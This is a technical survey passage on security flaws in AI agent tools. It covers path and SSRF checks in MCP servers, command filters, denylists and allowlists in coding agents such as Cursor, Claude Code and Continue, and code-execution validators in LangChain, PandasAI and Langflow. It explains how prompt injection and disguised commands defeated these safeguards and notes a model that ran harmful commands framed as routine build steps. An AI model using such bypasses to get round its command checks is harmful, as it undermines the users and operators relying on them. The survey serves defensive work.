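Sources disagree about the cause of the flaw. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* attributes it to incomplete path normalisation and concludes that a check must use the same normalised path as the tool. That is good advice, but the code that Cyata published has no comparison at all, so better normalisation alone would not have fixed it. A developer looking for similar flaws should first check that code enforces each start-up limit, then examine the quality of that code.

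The December repair also covered only one argument. The server's tool for choosing which files to include in the next recorded version of a Git repository accepted a list of file names. GitLab's *CVE-2026-27735* (2026) records that the tool didn't check whether those files were inside the repository, and that the Python library it used didn't check relative paths either. An agent could therefore add a private file from elsewhere on the machine to the repository and upload it with its work. Anthropic's fix, in version 2026.1.14, passes the names to the Git program, which rejects paths outside the repository. GitLab also records that the maintainers removed a related tool, which created repositories in any folder, because the server was meant to work on existing repositories.

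### Web addresses as a second route

A tool that fetches web pages can expose local files, because an address beginning with `file:` names a file on the disk. Other addresses lead to services that only the machine itself or its private network can reach, including administration pages that trust any request from inside. Making a server send such requests for an outsider is called server-side request forgery (SSRF).

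The Markdownify MCP server converts web pages and documents to Markdown, a simple text format. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* shows that its web page tool checked only that the address it received wasn't empty. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability catalogue, published the flaw as CVE-2025-5276 on 29 May 2025 and lists three affected tools, for web pages, Bing searches and YouTube. An attacker could use a prompt to make these tools request addresses of the attacker's choice and return the responses. On the same day, GitLab's *CVE-2025-5273* (2025) recorded that another Markdownify tool let attackers read any local file.

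The maintainer patched the address flaw by making the tool accept only `http:` and `https:` addresses and refuse private IP addresses, which are reserved for internal networks. A user soon commented that the logic was minimal and had the same weaknesses as the project it came from.

On 10 December 2025 a second entry, CVE-2025-65512, confirmed that the patch was incomplete. Snyk's *Server-side Request Forgery (SSRF) Affecting mcp-markdownify-server package, versions* (2025) gives two reasons. The patch looked for private addresses in the text of the request, but a host name can lead to a private address without looking like one. The tool also followed redirects to other addresses without checking them.

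These flaws resemble the path flaws. A host name, like a symbolic link, has to be resolved before its destination is known, and a redirect, also like a link, can lead to another location. The owner of a host name can also change the IP address behind it between the tool's check and its connection, just as a file can be swapped between a check and its use.

The repair is similar as well:

1. Parse the address once and accept only `http:` or `https:`.
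2. Look up the numerical addresses behind the host name.
3. Refuse the request if any of them is private or belongs to the machine itself.
4. Connect to an address from that same lookup, without looking the name up again.
5. Start again from step 1 for every redirect.

*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* treats the failed patch as evidence against relying on code-level repairs, which it considers ad hoc and incomplete. The case is weaker evidence for this than the paper suggests, because the patch left out two specific steps that a developer can add in code. It does show that a maintainer may need more than one attempt, and that users can't assume a published patch has fixed the flaw. Snyk's entry for the incomplete patch lists no fixed version. GCVE's record of the original flaw, updated in August 2026, now lists only versions before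 1.0.0 as affected, but that doesn't establish whether version 1.0.0 also handles host names and redirects correctly.

### How far the case reports go

These reports are good evidence of how path checks fail, because anyone can trace a bad path through the faulty code in the Filesystem and git servers and see which change would stop it. The reports also support part of the claim that strict validation blocks attacks, since a more exact check, or the removal of an unnecessary tool, would have fixed each reported flaw.

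These reports can't show how common such flaws are. Researchers tend to examine popular and official software, and advisories cover only checks that fail. Eve looked at a few other file servers and concluded that the search flaw was not systemic, because Anthropic's server and two others checked entries properly. But one researcher chose this handful of projects, and it did not include the faulty servers in the NVD and OSV entries. Estimating a rate would require a sample of servers chosen without regard to whether anyone had reported a flaw.

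The reports also do not show that criminals were using these flaws. In MITRE's record for the git server, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, listed no known exploitation on 18 December 2025. For the original Markdownify flaw, CISA listed only a proof of concept, a demonstration that an attack is possible.

Sources disagree about the severity of CVE-2025-68145. MITRE scores it at 6.4 out of 10, or medium. GitLab's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025) scores it at 8.1, or high, using an older version of the scoring system, and *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* counts it as critical. Because of such differences, anyone counting severe flaws across many servers will get different totals from different catalogues. MITRE and GitLab also disagree about the first safe version, which MITRE lists as 2025.12.17 and GitLab as 2025.12.18. Installing 2025.12.18 satisfies both advisories.

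### Secrets inside the permitted folder

Even a perfect path check allows access to secrets stored inside the permitted directory, `/srv/data`. Software projects often keep passwords and access keys in a settings file next to the code. In a Git repository, a password deleted last year may still be in the history.

The folder's contents can also change after the user chooses it. If another tool copies a private file into `/srv/data`, the path check will treat it like any other file there. The flaw in the git server's file list similarly brought outside files into a repository that the agent was allowed to read and upload.

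Reading a secret doesn't immediately give it to an attacker. Cyata notes that the git server's flaws put file contents into the model's input but didn't send them anywhere. Sending them out takes another step, such as an email or a web request, and many agents have tools for both. The safest course is to keep secrets out of the folder. Where that is impractical, the operator can run the file tool under an account without permission to read them, so the operating system refuses the request even though the path is valid.

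## Reported flaws in command checks and their repairs

A path check only has to determine where a file is on the disk. Commands are harder to check because a command can contain a program's name, its options, several file paths and instructions to the shell (the program that interprets typed commands). How much of this a developer has to check depends on how the tool builds the command.

### Four ways to build a command

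Suppose an assistant can search a file of meeting notes. The model supplies the search term, and the tool runs `grep`, a standard program that prints the lines containing a given piece of text. Even harmless searches can go wrong, such as a search for notes about `R&D` or for a laboratory freezer temperature of `-5`.

The weakest design pastes the term into a string and hands the string to a shell:

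```text
grep R&D notes.txt
```

In a shell, `&` ends one command and begins another. The shell therefore runs `grep R` and then tries to run a program named `D` on the notes. Usually no such program exists and the search fails, but an attacker would put the name of a real program after the ampersand, which is called command injection. OSV's *GHSA-3ch2-jxxc-v4xf* (2025) records a case in create-mcp-server-stdio, an MCP server that used `exec`, a Node.js function that passes a string to a shell. The flaw has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

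The second design keeps the shell but checks the string first. A filter that rejects `&` stops this injection, but it also blocks the legitimate search for `R&D`, and it has to cover every other character with a special meaning in the shell. The developer could instead escape the search term so that the shell treats it as plain text. This works if the developer escapes every value according to the rules of the shell that will run the command.

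The third design does without the shell. The tool chooses a permitted program and gives the operating system a list of separate arguments:

```text
["grep", "R&D", "notes.txt"]
```

Now `grep` receives `R&D` as one piece of text and finds it. No character in the term can start a second command, because no shell reads the list. The search for `-5` still fails because `grep` interprets a hyphen followed by a number as an option, in this case to show five lines of context around each match. It then takes `notes.txt` as the text to look for. This is argument injection, which the user has caused here by accident.

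In the fourth design, a narrow function accepts only a search term and a number of context lines, and builds the rest of the command itself:

```text
["grep", "-F", "-C", "2", "--", "-5", "notes.txt"]
```

`-F` makes `grep` treat the term as plain text rather than a pattern, and `-C 2` makes it print two lines of context. The `--` marks the end of the options, so `grep` treats everything after it as data.

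| Design | Search for `R&D` | Search for `-5` |
|---|---|---|
| String handed to a shell | Shell starts a second command | `grep` reads an option |
| Shell string with a filter | Filter refuses the search, if it covers `&` | `grep` reads an option, unless the filter covers options too |
| Permitted program with a list of arguments | Works | `grep` reads an option |
| Narrow function | Works | Works |

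### Argument injection and its repair

A misread option is a minor nuisance with `grep` and `-5`, but many ordinary programs have options that write output to a file or start a helper program. An attacker who controls one of those options may not need a second command.

Anthropic's Git server had this flaw as well as the missing path comparison. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025), covers two tools, one that compares versions of a project and one that switches between them. Both were meant to receive the name of a revision, or saved version, but they passed whatever the model supplied straight to Git. Git treated any value that looked like an option as one, so an attacker could overwrite files.

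The repaired server first rejects any value that starts with a hyphen, because someone could deliberately name a revision to resemble an option and Git's lookup might accept it. The server then has Git look the value up, which catches invented names, and proceeds only if the value names a real revision. An end-of-options marker (`--`) would have been awkward because Git uses it to separate revisions from file names, and would have read the value as a file name.

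*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, a secondary account, presents this flaw as a critical shell injection and concludes that developers should avoid the shell. The official record classes it as argument injection, rates its severity as medium (6.3), and doesn't mention a shell. A developer who followed the secondary account and only removed shells from a similar server would leave this kind of flaw in place. GitLab's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025) agrees with the official record about the cause, although the two again differ over the first safe version.

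A tool can also lose the benefit of separate arguments if it assembles them carelessly. The server mcp-server-kubernetes lets an agent manage Kubernetes, a system that runs applications across many machines, through a program called `kubectl`. MITRE's *CVE-2026-39884* records that one of the server's tools joined the values into a string and then split it at every space. A space inside a value therefore created a new argument, which could be an option that opened an internal service to the network. The server's other tools already built their arguments directly as a list, and the maintainers fixed this one in version 3.5.0.

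Wiz's *CVE-2026-39884* (2026) shows repair code that puts each value in its own list element, and says that this prevents flag injection whatever the input contains. The repair does prevent injection through spaces, but a value that begins with a hyphen can generally still be read as a flag, which was the problem in the Git server.

A tool that enforces argument types never passes on a value that looks like an option, and it also catches ordinary mistakes. A port must be a whole number in a known range, a resource type must come from a short list, and a Kubernetes name must follow a published rule that allows only certain characters and requires a letter or digit at the start.

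Free text, such as a search term, has no such rule, so it needs the marker. *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents*, an October 2025 post by the security company Trail of Bits, advises developers to always put `--` before user input and to keep the shell switched off. The company's researchers had got an agent to run code through a file-search function that looked like the fourth design but added the search term without the marker. Some programs don't support the marker, and it only prevents a value from being read as an option. If the value is a file path, the tool must still check where the path leads.

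### When the agent needs a shell

Narrow functions suit a notes assistant, but a coding agent has to build software, run tests and install packages in projects its developers have never seen. Nobody can write a function for each of those jobs in advance, so most coding agents have a general shell tool and the model writes the whole command, as in the second design.

The shell rewrites a command after the filter has checked it, so the filter can miss what the command will do. If the model writes `ls $HOME`, a filter that searches the text finds no folder name, but the shell replaces `$HOME` with the user's home folder and lists its contents. This is the parser disagreement described earlier, with the shell as the second parser.

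*GuardFall*, a survey published by the security company Adversa AI on 30 June 2026, examined eleven popular open-source agents. The researchers extracted the command filter from each agent that had one and fed the filter disguised destructive commands. They then attacked the working agents, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model. They found a way to run harmful commands in ten of the eleven agents, but only five of those ten had a security filter that the tests could defeat.

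| Protection | Agents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on the raw text | Hermes, opencode, Goose | Nearly everything got through: 16 of 16 test commands in opencode, 22 of 23 in Goose |
| Filter that first splits the command into words | Cline (optional), Roo Code | 2 of 13 got through in Cline with its stricter settings, 4 of 18 in Roo Code |
| A person approves commands, with no filter | Aider, Plandex, Open Interpreter | No protection once a setting turns approval off |
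| A container, which is a kind of sandbox | OpenHands, SWE-agent | The host machine stayed safe until the user chose to run without the container |

The number of patterns in a filter made little difference. Hermes had thirty and still failed against all five kinds of disguised command. Splitting the command into words, as the shell does, helped far more.

According to Adversa AI, these attacks had two preconditions. First, the model had to write the harmful command. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused when asked directly but often complied when the command appeared to be a routine part of building a project. Second, the command had to run without review. Automated build systems commonly run commands this way, and in Aider, a settings file inside a downloaded project could turn on automatic test commands without the user choosing it.

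### What Continue did differently

The eleventh agent, Continue, checks a command in five steps:

1. It splits the command into words as the shell would, removing quotation marks.
2. If a word contains a variable such as `$HOME`, it asks the user, because the text alone doesn't reveal what the shell will put there.
3. If one command contains another, it checks the inner one by the same rules and gives the outer one no more freedom than the inner one gets. People use such nesting to create a folder named after the current month, for example.
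4. If the command sends text to a program that would run it as code, it asks the user.
5. It always refuses commands on a short list of destructive ones, whatever the user's settings.

The second and fourth steps set this design apart. When Continue is uncertain what a command will do, it stops and asks instead of trying to work it out. Cautious checkers of this kind are still possible under Rice's theorem.

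Adversa AI put 21 disguised commands through these checks, and none was approved automatically. In live tests with default settings, Continue blocked the six of 24 harmful commands that were on its always-refuse list and asked about the other 18, which a person would have had to refuse. Continue's command-line version also has an automatic mode that skips the questions. In that mode, the six stayed blocked, but the other 18 ran or would have run.

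Continue's users must answer several prompts per session about safe commands, and Adversa AI concedes that this friction drives people to automatic modes. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) cites a figure from Anthropic that users accept 93% of approval requests, and concludes that people approve almost without looking. The figure alone can't establish that, because most requests may deserve approval. Judging how well people review commands requires measuring how often they catch the rare bad one.

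Adversa AI also reports that Continue's check can miss a command nested inside a quoted argument and has no general way to tell which options make a harmless program destructive. Given those gaps and the results in automatic mode, the survey's description of Continue's design as "sound" is too generous. The design is still much better than the other filters in the survey, and Adversa AI estimates that an experienced engineer could copy it in two days.

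### How much a denylist misses

A filter needs a rule for which commands to block, even if it parses every command exactly as the shell does. Many users write this rule as a denylist. Chen and Lin collected 1,709 denylists from public projects that use Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode, which are agents that run shell commands.

One project used a denylist to keep its agent away from `.env` files, which often hold passwords. The list named six programs that display text but omitted other standard programs that can display the same passwords, including ones for copying and comparing files.

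To find such omissions on a large scale, Chen and Lin had a language model read the manuals of the programs on an ordinary Linux system and suggest which of them could read, write, create, delete or copy a file, or change its permissions or owner. They tested each suggestion in a sandbox. To test reading, for example, they put a secret word in a file and checked whether it appeared in the program's output. They then compared the results with the denylists. Among denylists that blocked at least one way of performing a given operation, between 69.0% and 98.6% missed at least one other way, depending on the operation.

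The sandbox test shows that the missed commands work, and the true number is likely higher because the model probably overlooked some. The study's weak point is how it infers what a list's author wanted to block. If a list blocks one command that can delete files, the study assumes the author meant to block all deletion. Someone who bans Python only to stop the agent from running arbitrary code is therefore counted as having tried and failed to block deletion, so some of the "fragile" lists may work exactly as intended.

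On a basic system, before the user installs anything, a denylist that blocks some ways of reading a file would need an average of 217 more commands to block them all. For changing a file's permissions, the average is only 3, so a denylist can be practical for an operation that few programs perform.

Chen and Lin found that less popular programs were more likely to be missing from the lists, which suggests that list authors hadn't thought of them. Programs with several uses were missing from a median of 664 lists, against 281 for programs with a single use, perhaps because list authors wanted to keep them available for legitimate work. More effort can fix the oversights but not any deliberate omissions, because those programs are both useful and dangerous.

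### From denylists to allowlists

With an allowlist, the agent asks the user before running any program that isn't listed. A denylist lets unlisted programs run, so leaving out a dangerous one can allow a break-in. In Adversa AI's small comparison using Cline, the denylist alone let through 8 of 13 disguised commands, and adding an allowlist cut that to 2 of the same 13.

In 2025, Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, removed a feature that let users list commands its automatic mode must not run. Researchers at Backslash Security had found at least four ways around the list. Information Security Buzz reported that Cursor would retire the feature in version 1.3, and Backslash Security later confirmed that it was gone.

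Cursor's allowlist also had flaws. MITRE's *CVE-2025-54131* (2025) records that, before version 1.3, an attacker could get a command past the allowlist by nesting it inside a permitted one. HiddenLayer's *Allowlist Bypass in Run Terminal Tool Allows Arbitrary Code Execution* (2025) describes another parsing mistake, with a similar effect, in versions from 1.3.4 until 2.0. HiddenLayer, a security company, reported it in July 2025, and the fix took until November. Cursor replied that the allowlist was "best-effort, not a security boundary" and recommended its sandbox, which at the time worked only on macOS.

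Cursor 2.0 made the allowlist less prominent. In *Tool/command allow-list gone in 2.0?*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user who couldn't find it learned that it still existed under a setting named "Legacy Terminal Tool". According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-22708* (2026), before version 2.3 some commands built into the shell could run without being on the list. An attacker could use them to change environment variables, which are settings that other programs read, and so alter what the permitted commands did.

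Claude Code ran certain commands without asking because they normally only read data, and it used patterns to block their dangerous options. *Pwning Claude Code in 8 Different Ways* (RyotaK, 2026) reports eight ways to run code despite these patterns. Some used options that the patterns had left out, while others relied on differences between how Claude Code and the command read the same text. MITRE's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025) lists version 1.0.93 as the fix, and RyotaK writes that Anthropic replaced the blocklist with an allowlist.

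That change solved the problem of forgotten options better than the problem of misread commands. Three later advisories concern Claude Code's parsing:

- OSV's *GHSA-7mv8-j34q-vp7q* (2025), from November 2025, describes an error in parsing `sed`, a text-editing command, that let an attacker write to any file.
- OSV's *GHSA-qgqw-h4xq-7w8w* (2026), from February 2026, describes an error involving `find`, a file-search command, that let untrusted commands run without the user's approval. It affected every version before 2.0.72.
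- OSV's *GHSA-mhg7-666j-cqg4* (2026), from the same week, describes another route to writing files, this time through `sed` combined with a second command.

These advisories show that an allowlist is only as reliable as the code that identifies the command being checked. They don't prove that the allowlist was no better, because Claude Code gained features and attracted more researchers over the same months, and advisories don't include the attacks that the new rules stopped.

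An allowlist can also permit too many commands. OSV's *GHSA-x5gv-jw7f-j6xj* (2025) attributes a flaw in Claude Code to an "overly broad allowlist of safe commands", which let the agent read a file and send its contents over the network without asking. HiddenLayer reports that in September 2026 Mistral's coding agent, Vibe, automatically approved 31 commands without checking which files they touched, and that its permission check ignored environment variables placed in front of a command, which could make a permitted program such as Git run an attacker's code.

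Anthropic now warns in its guide to Claude Code's permissions that patterns meant to restrict a command's arguments are fragile. The company still uses a denylist in Claude Code's auto mode, where commands on a built-in list of those that can run arbitrary code go to a second model for judgement, so that a user's own allowlist can't approve them by itself. Chen and Lin found that this list had missed a standard text-processing program that can start a shell, and reported the omission to Anthropic.

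### Which design to choose

Trail of Bits ranks a sandbox as the best defence, followed by narrow functions that separate arguments properly, and then lists of "safe" commands. On three popular agent platforms, its researchers ran code without the user's approval by giving harmful options to commands that the agent had approved in advance. They consider such lists "fundamentally flawed" without a sandbox, because blocking all options would make the commands useless, and blocking only the dangerous ones requires understanding hundreds of options across many programs.

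Trail of Bits recommends that developers who keep a list anyway cut it drastically and regularly compare it with public catalogues of programs that attackers misuse. It also advises them to log every command and to involve the user again when a chain of tool calls looks suspicious.

A sandbox comes first because it doesn't depend on reading the command correctly. Lecture slides from UT Austin give the example of a rule that stops Claude's file-reading tool from opening the user's private keys. A shell command can still display the keys, because the rule governs the tool call and not the programs the call starts. An operating-system sandbox restricts those programs too. According to Anthropic's documentation, every process a command starts in Claude Code's sandbox inherits the same limits. When Adversa AI had SWE-agent run a command to delete everything on the disk, the command wrecked a disposable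 container but left the test file on the host unchanged.

Adversa AI nevertheless prefers a check like Continue's for agents that run on a developer's own computer. It argues that a container protects little when the agent must edit the real project with real credentials in reach, and that users often switch containers off. Both points are fair, but the second applies equally to Continue, whose automatic mode let most of the test commands through. The first depends partly on what the developer leaves within the agent's reach. One stopgap Adversa AI suggests is to start the agent with a temporary home folder. The agent can still damage the project, but it won't find the user's keys and cloud credentials where programs normally look for them.

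## Reported flaws in tools that run generated code

Some agents let the model write whole programs as well as shell commands. One reason, according to Park in *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part II*, is that language models are weak at arithmetic, so an agent gets a more accurate answer by writing and running a short script. Data-analysis agents do the same to summarise a spreadsheet or draw a chart. Workflow builders let people assemble an agent from blocks, each with its own code.

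Validation is weakest in tools that run generated code because the permitted input is a program. A path check can test whether a file is inside an allowed folder, but a tool that accepts any Python script has no equivalent test. A script can use the same function to load the user's spreadsheet or steal a key. Since Rice's theorem rules out a perfect checker, developers have tried searching the code for suspicious features.

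### LangChain's list of forbidden code

LangChain, a popular library for building agents, included a component for word problems called PALChain. Suppose a user asks how many pens Ana has left if she buys 3 boxes of 12 and gives away 5. The model might write this program:

```python
def solution():
    pens = 3 * 12
    return pens - 5
```

PALChain ran the program with `exec`, a Python function that executes text as code, and returned the answer, 31. Wiz's *CVE-2023-36258* records that PALChain did not properly validate the code. An attacker who could influence the question could get the model to write a harmful program, which PALChain would then run.

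LangChain responded with a check that parsed the program into a syntax tree and searched the tree for forbidden code. NVD's *CVE-2023-44467 Detail* describes how to bypass this check, and Averlon's *CVE-2024-27444* describes how to bypass the check that followed.

| Flaw | What the check inspected | What it missed | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-36258 | Nothing | All harmful code | A search for import statements and certain functions |
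| CVE-2023-44467 | Import statements and certain functions | A built-in function that also performs imports | A longer list, in version 0.0.306 |
| CVE-2024-27444 | The longer list | Special attributes that lead from ordinary values to the rest of Python | A still longer list, in version 0.1.8 |

The check used a proper parser and parsed Python correctly, but it was a denylist, and Python has many ways to perform the same operation. A program can also build a forbidden name from pieces at runtime, so that the name never appears in the syntax tree. The word problem needed only multiplication and subtraction, so a rule that allowed only arithmetic would have stopped all three attacks without anyone having to foresee them.

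The public records also differ on which version contained the first fix. Wiz lists 0.0.236, while CIRCL's *GHSA-2qmj-7962-cjq8* (2023), a copy of GitHub's record, lists 0.0.247. Anyone still using this component needs the later fixes in either case.

### PandasAI and the move to a sandbox

PandasAI answers questions about data tables. *From Prompts to Pwns* (Lynch and Harang, 2025), a talk by two NVIDIA security specialists, traces a request to summarise a table. The model writes Python code, PandasAI runs it on the host machine, and the model turns the result into an ordinary sentence. The user may never see the code.

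According to the CERT Coordination Center's *PandasAI interactive prompt function can be exploited to run arbitrary Python code* (2025), PandasAI's defences included a ban on importing certain modules, protections against manipulative prompts, and allowlists. NVIDIA's researchers bypassed all of them in versions up to 2.4.3, and the flaw is listed as CVE-2024-12366. An allowlist of libraries offers limited protection because PandasAI is built around pandas, which can read and write files.

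The attack required access to the chat prompt. On a laptop where only the owner types questions, it would give the owner little access they don't already have. The attack is much more serious on a shared server, where a customer who should only be able to ask about sales figures could take over the machine.

PandasAI's developer, SinaptikAI, released a sandbox and added three security settings (standard, advanced and none), leaving each operator to decide how much protection is enough. The sandbox is the bigger change because it limits what a harmful program can reach even if every check on the code fails.

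### How Langflow's validator ran the code it was checking

Langflow is an open-source program for building agents by connecting blocks on a screen. Users can edit the Python code behind each block. *Unsafe at Any Speed*, a report by Sunkavally (2025) for the security company Horizon3, explains that Langflow deliberately lets any logged-in user run this code on the server without a sandbox. Sunkavally wanted to know what someone without an account could do.

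Langflow had an endpoint, an address on the server that accepts requests, for checking whether a user's code was valid. It parsed the code and picked out the import statements and function definitions. It then tested each import by performing it, and each definition by executing it. Executing a definition sounds safe, because Python doesn't run the body of a function until something calls it. But Python does run some other parts of the definition, as in this harmless example:

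```python
def report(day=today()):
    print(day)
```

Python calls `today()` when it executes the definition, because it needs a default value for `day`. It doesn't run `print` until something calls `report`. Python also evaluates decorators, which are expressions written above a function to modify it, when it executes the definition. An attacker could put harmful code in a default value or a decorator, and the validator would run it.

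Anyone who could reach the server could use the endpoint without logging in. Sunkavally reported the flaw, CVE-2025-3248, on 22 February 2025, and Langflow fixed it in version 1.3.0, released on 31 March. By 9 April, when a third party published an exploit, more than 500 Langflow servers were exposed to the internet.

The Langflow flaw combines an authentication failure with a validation failure, and Langflow fixed only the first, by requiring a login. GCVE's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025) classifies the flaw as missing authentication and shows that NVD also classifies it as code injection. Langflow could have fixed the validator by stopping after parsing, which runs no code, or by executing the definitions in a sandbox.

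The unrepaired half was reported as a separate vulnerability in July 2026. According to IBM's description, reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2026-8481* (2026), any logged-in user could run any code through the same endpoint in versions up to and including 1.10.0. IBM, which now handles Langflow's vulnerability reports, scored this at 9.9 out of 10. Sunkavally had called the same ability "remote code execution as a feature". Both views are defensible, depending on whether an account is supposed to give someone control of the server.

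The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) reports that people could meet the login requirement without a password because an automatic login setting, still on by default in version 1.12.8, signed them in as superusers. Langflow's code included a warning that the setting was only for development.

### An endpoint that had to stay public

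CVE-2026-33017 affects Langflow, which lets people publish a flow (its term for a finished workflow), such as a chatbot, for visitors to use without an account. Requiring a login could not have fixed the flaw, because public flows are meant to work without one. OSV's *GHSA-vwmf-pq79-vjvx* (2026) explains that the endpoint for these flows also accepted an optional copy of the flow's contents. If a visitor supplied one, Langflow used it in place of the owner's stored version and ran any Python it contained without a sandbox. Some of that code ran while Langflow was still assembling the flow.

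The advisory recommends removing the optional input so that visitors can send messages to a flow but not code. This is a better repair than adding a code checker, because chatbot visitors don't need to supply Python. It also resembles parameterisation, in that the owner sets the program and the visitor supplies only data.

OSV's *CVE-2026-48519* describes the same ability to supply code through the same public feature in versions before 1.9.2. The earlier advisory had listed 1.8.1 as the last affected version, so the first fix was probably incomplete.

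### Checks on generated code in 2026

Langflow later gained an assistant that writes new blocks on request, along with more checks on code. In August 2026, IBM's *Langflow OSS is affected by arbitrary code execution* disclosed seven flaws in this area, all fixed in version 1.11.0. One of them, CVE-2026-9196, repeated the mistake of 2025, because Langflow validated the assistant's code by running it on the server. The code could therefore contact other machines or access files before the user had approved it. Two others were weaknesses in the syntax tree scan and the import check, kinds of inspection that had also failed in LangChain.

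The flaw in Langflow's strictest mode, CVE-2026-9201, is different because the underlying idea was sound. In this optional mode, Langflow ran only code that matched a trusted template. This kind of allowlist doesn't have to judge what a program does, because a person has already approved the exact text. To check for a match, Langflow compared hashes, which are fixed-length fingerprints calculated from the code. It used SHA-256, which produces 256 bits, but compared only some of them. If a system compares *n* bits, an attacker needs about 2ⁿ attempts to find different code that matches a given template, so every discarded bit halves the work. The search is infeasible with all 256 bits, but with far fewer it may take an ordinary computer only a short time. The fix is to compare the whole hash.

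IBM disclosed four more flaws on 28 October, two of them critical and exploitable without an account. The Hacker News reports that IBM attributes CVE-2026-93680 to improper authentication and CVE-2026-110186 to improper control of code generation, so only the second concerns the code itself. IBM also says one of the four can be exploited through the listing of MCP tools, a step many developers would expect to be harmless.

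Version 1.13.0 fixed all four and turned automatic login off by default. However, Intruder's *CVE-2026-127067* (2026), published on 3 December, describes an authorisation flaw in 1.13.0 that can expose or alter stored data, and advises users to install 1.13.1 or later.

### Which Langflow flaws attackers used

Attackers have exploited several Langflow flaws, unlike the file-path flaws described earlier. The main source for this is CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which lists flaws for which the agency has evidence of exploitation.

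| Flaw | What failed | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | Login missing from a validator that ran code | CISA, May 2025 |
| CVE-2025-34291 | Check on where a request came from | Singapore's government, May 2026 |
| CVE-2026-33017 | Public endpoint accepted code | CISA, March 2026 |
| CVE-2026-9198 | Several server functions that an outsider could combine to run code | CISA, August 2026 |
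| CVE-2026-0768 | Code execution without a login | Press report, September 2026 |
| CVE-2026-93680 | Authentication | Not in CISA's catalogue on 30 October 2026 |
| CVE-2026-110186 | Control of generated code | Not in CISA's catalogue on 30 October 2026 |

SC Media's *Critical Langflow AI bug exploited within 20 hours added to CISA list* reports that decoy servers run by the security company Sysdig recorded attempts to exploit CVE-2026-33017 on 18 March, a day after the advisory appeared. GCVE's record shows 32 connections to decoys run by the Shadowserver Foundation on 22 July 2026, all aimed at the flaw that Langflow had fixed 16 months earlier. Decoys record only attempts, so these figures don't show how many real servers attackers broke into.

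The other entries come from the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in Langflow* (2026), ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026) and Arghire's *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (2026). A public attack toolkit already has a module for the October authentication flaw that connects without credentials and lists a server's tools, but doesn't run code. The flaws were not in CISA's catalogue two days after disclosure, but this is weak evidence that nobody was exploiting them.

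Input validation mattered less in these attacks than the term "code injection", used in several of the advisories, implies. At least two of the exploited flaws depended on a missing login or a failure to check where a request came from, and a third depended on an input that visitors never needed. A stricter scan of the Python code might have stopped some attackers, but Langflow is designed to run Python that its users write, so the scan would have had to allow most of it. Controlling who could supply code was a more promising defence than scanning the code.

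### Templates and saved objects

A tool that doesn't appear to accept code can also run it, for example through templates. A program that writes emails may store the template `Dear {{ name }}` and fill in each customer's name. Many template languages also allow calculations and function calls inside the braces. If the program passes the name to the template as a value, the template engine prints it as text, even if it contains an expression. But if the program pastes the name into the template before the engine processes it, the engine evaluates any expression in the name.

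Developers can fix this flaw by keeping templates fixed and passing untrusted text only as values. If users or models must write the templates themselves, the developer can choose a template language that only substitutes values, though templates then can't use loops or calculations. Security NEXT's *「Langflow」に複数の深刻な脆弱性* (2026) reports a related flaw, CVE-2026-19295, in which Langflow evaluated text in a flow template as code. A logged-in user could bypass a setting that disabled custom blocks and run commands on the server.

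The other route is through serialised objects. A program serialises an object by converting it into text or bytes, from which it can later rebuild the object. Python's `pickle` format can include instructions to call functions during rebuilding, so loading a malicious pickle can run code before the program inspects the result. GCVE's *CVE-2026-8476* (2026) records that Langflow loaded pickles from its disk cache without checking where they came from or whether anyone had altered them. This attack was also second-order, and it required some way to influence the cache, such as a malicious workflow input or access to the files.

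Switching to a format that holds only data, such as JSON, removes the instructions but may not make loading safe. LangChain saved its objects as JSON and marked each one with a reserved key. In CVE-2025-68664, disclosed in December 2025, its saving functions failed to escape that key when it appeared in ordinary data. If a prompt injection led the model to include the key in its output, LangChain could save the output as data and later load it as an object. This could expose secrets from environment variables and, in some circumstances, run code through a template.

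LangChain fixed the flaw by changing both its saving and loading functions. The saving functions now escape the reserved key, so data containing it is still loaded as data, and the loading functions rebuild only objects on an allowlist. LangChain also stopped reading secrets from the environment by default and blocked one powerful template language during loading. Developers whose applications load unusual objects must now add them to the allowlist.

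### Alternatives to judging code by inspection

A calculator doesn't need Python at all. It can use a restricted language, defined by a grammar as small as this one:

```text
expression = term,   then any number of "+ term" or "- term"
term       = factor, then any number of "* factor" or "/ factor"
factor     = a number, or "- factor", or "(" expression ")"
```

The grammar accepts `3 * 12 - 5`, which solves the problem about Ana's pens. The grammar has no names, functions or attributes, so no expression in it can refer to a file. The tool should also calculate the answer itself from the parsed tree. If it checks the expression and then passes the original text to Python, it again depends on two parsers interpreting that text identically.

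Each feature added to a custom language must be checked for new risks. Exponentiation lets a short expression tie up a server, since nine to the power of nine to the power of nine has about 370 million digits. Loops allow programs that never finish, so the tool needs a limit on the number of steps. Models may also make more mistakes in a custom language than in Python, because their training data contains far less of it.

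For data analysis, a developer can offer a fixed set of operations. To find average sales by region, the model would fill in a short form:

```json
{ "table": "sales", "group_by": "region", "measure": "amount", "operation": "mean" }
```

The tool checks the operation against a list and the column names against the actual table, then runs code that the developer wrote. This restores the strong guarantee for values from a fixed set. However, the tool can't answer questions that nobody anticipated, which are a large part of why people use these agents. The developer also has to watch for operations that accept a formula as text, because those reintroduce generated code.

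When an agent must run arbitrary Python, the remaining option is a sandbox designed on the assumption that the code is hostile. Lynch and Harang recommend isolating such code from sensitive data and from tools that use the network. An operator can give each job a disposable machine or container, a copy of only the data it needs, no credentials, and limits on time and memory. Park describes two kinds of sandbox already used in ChatGPT, containers for data analysis and a lighter environment inside the user's browser for Canvas.

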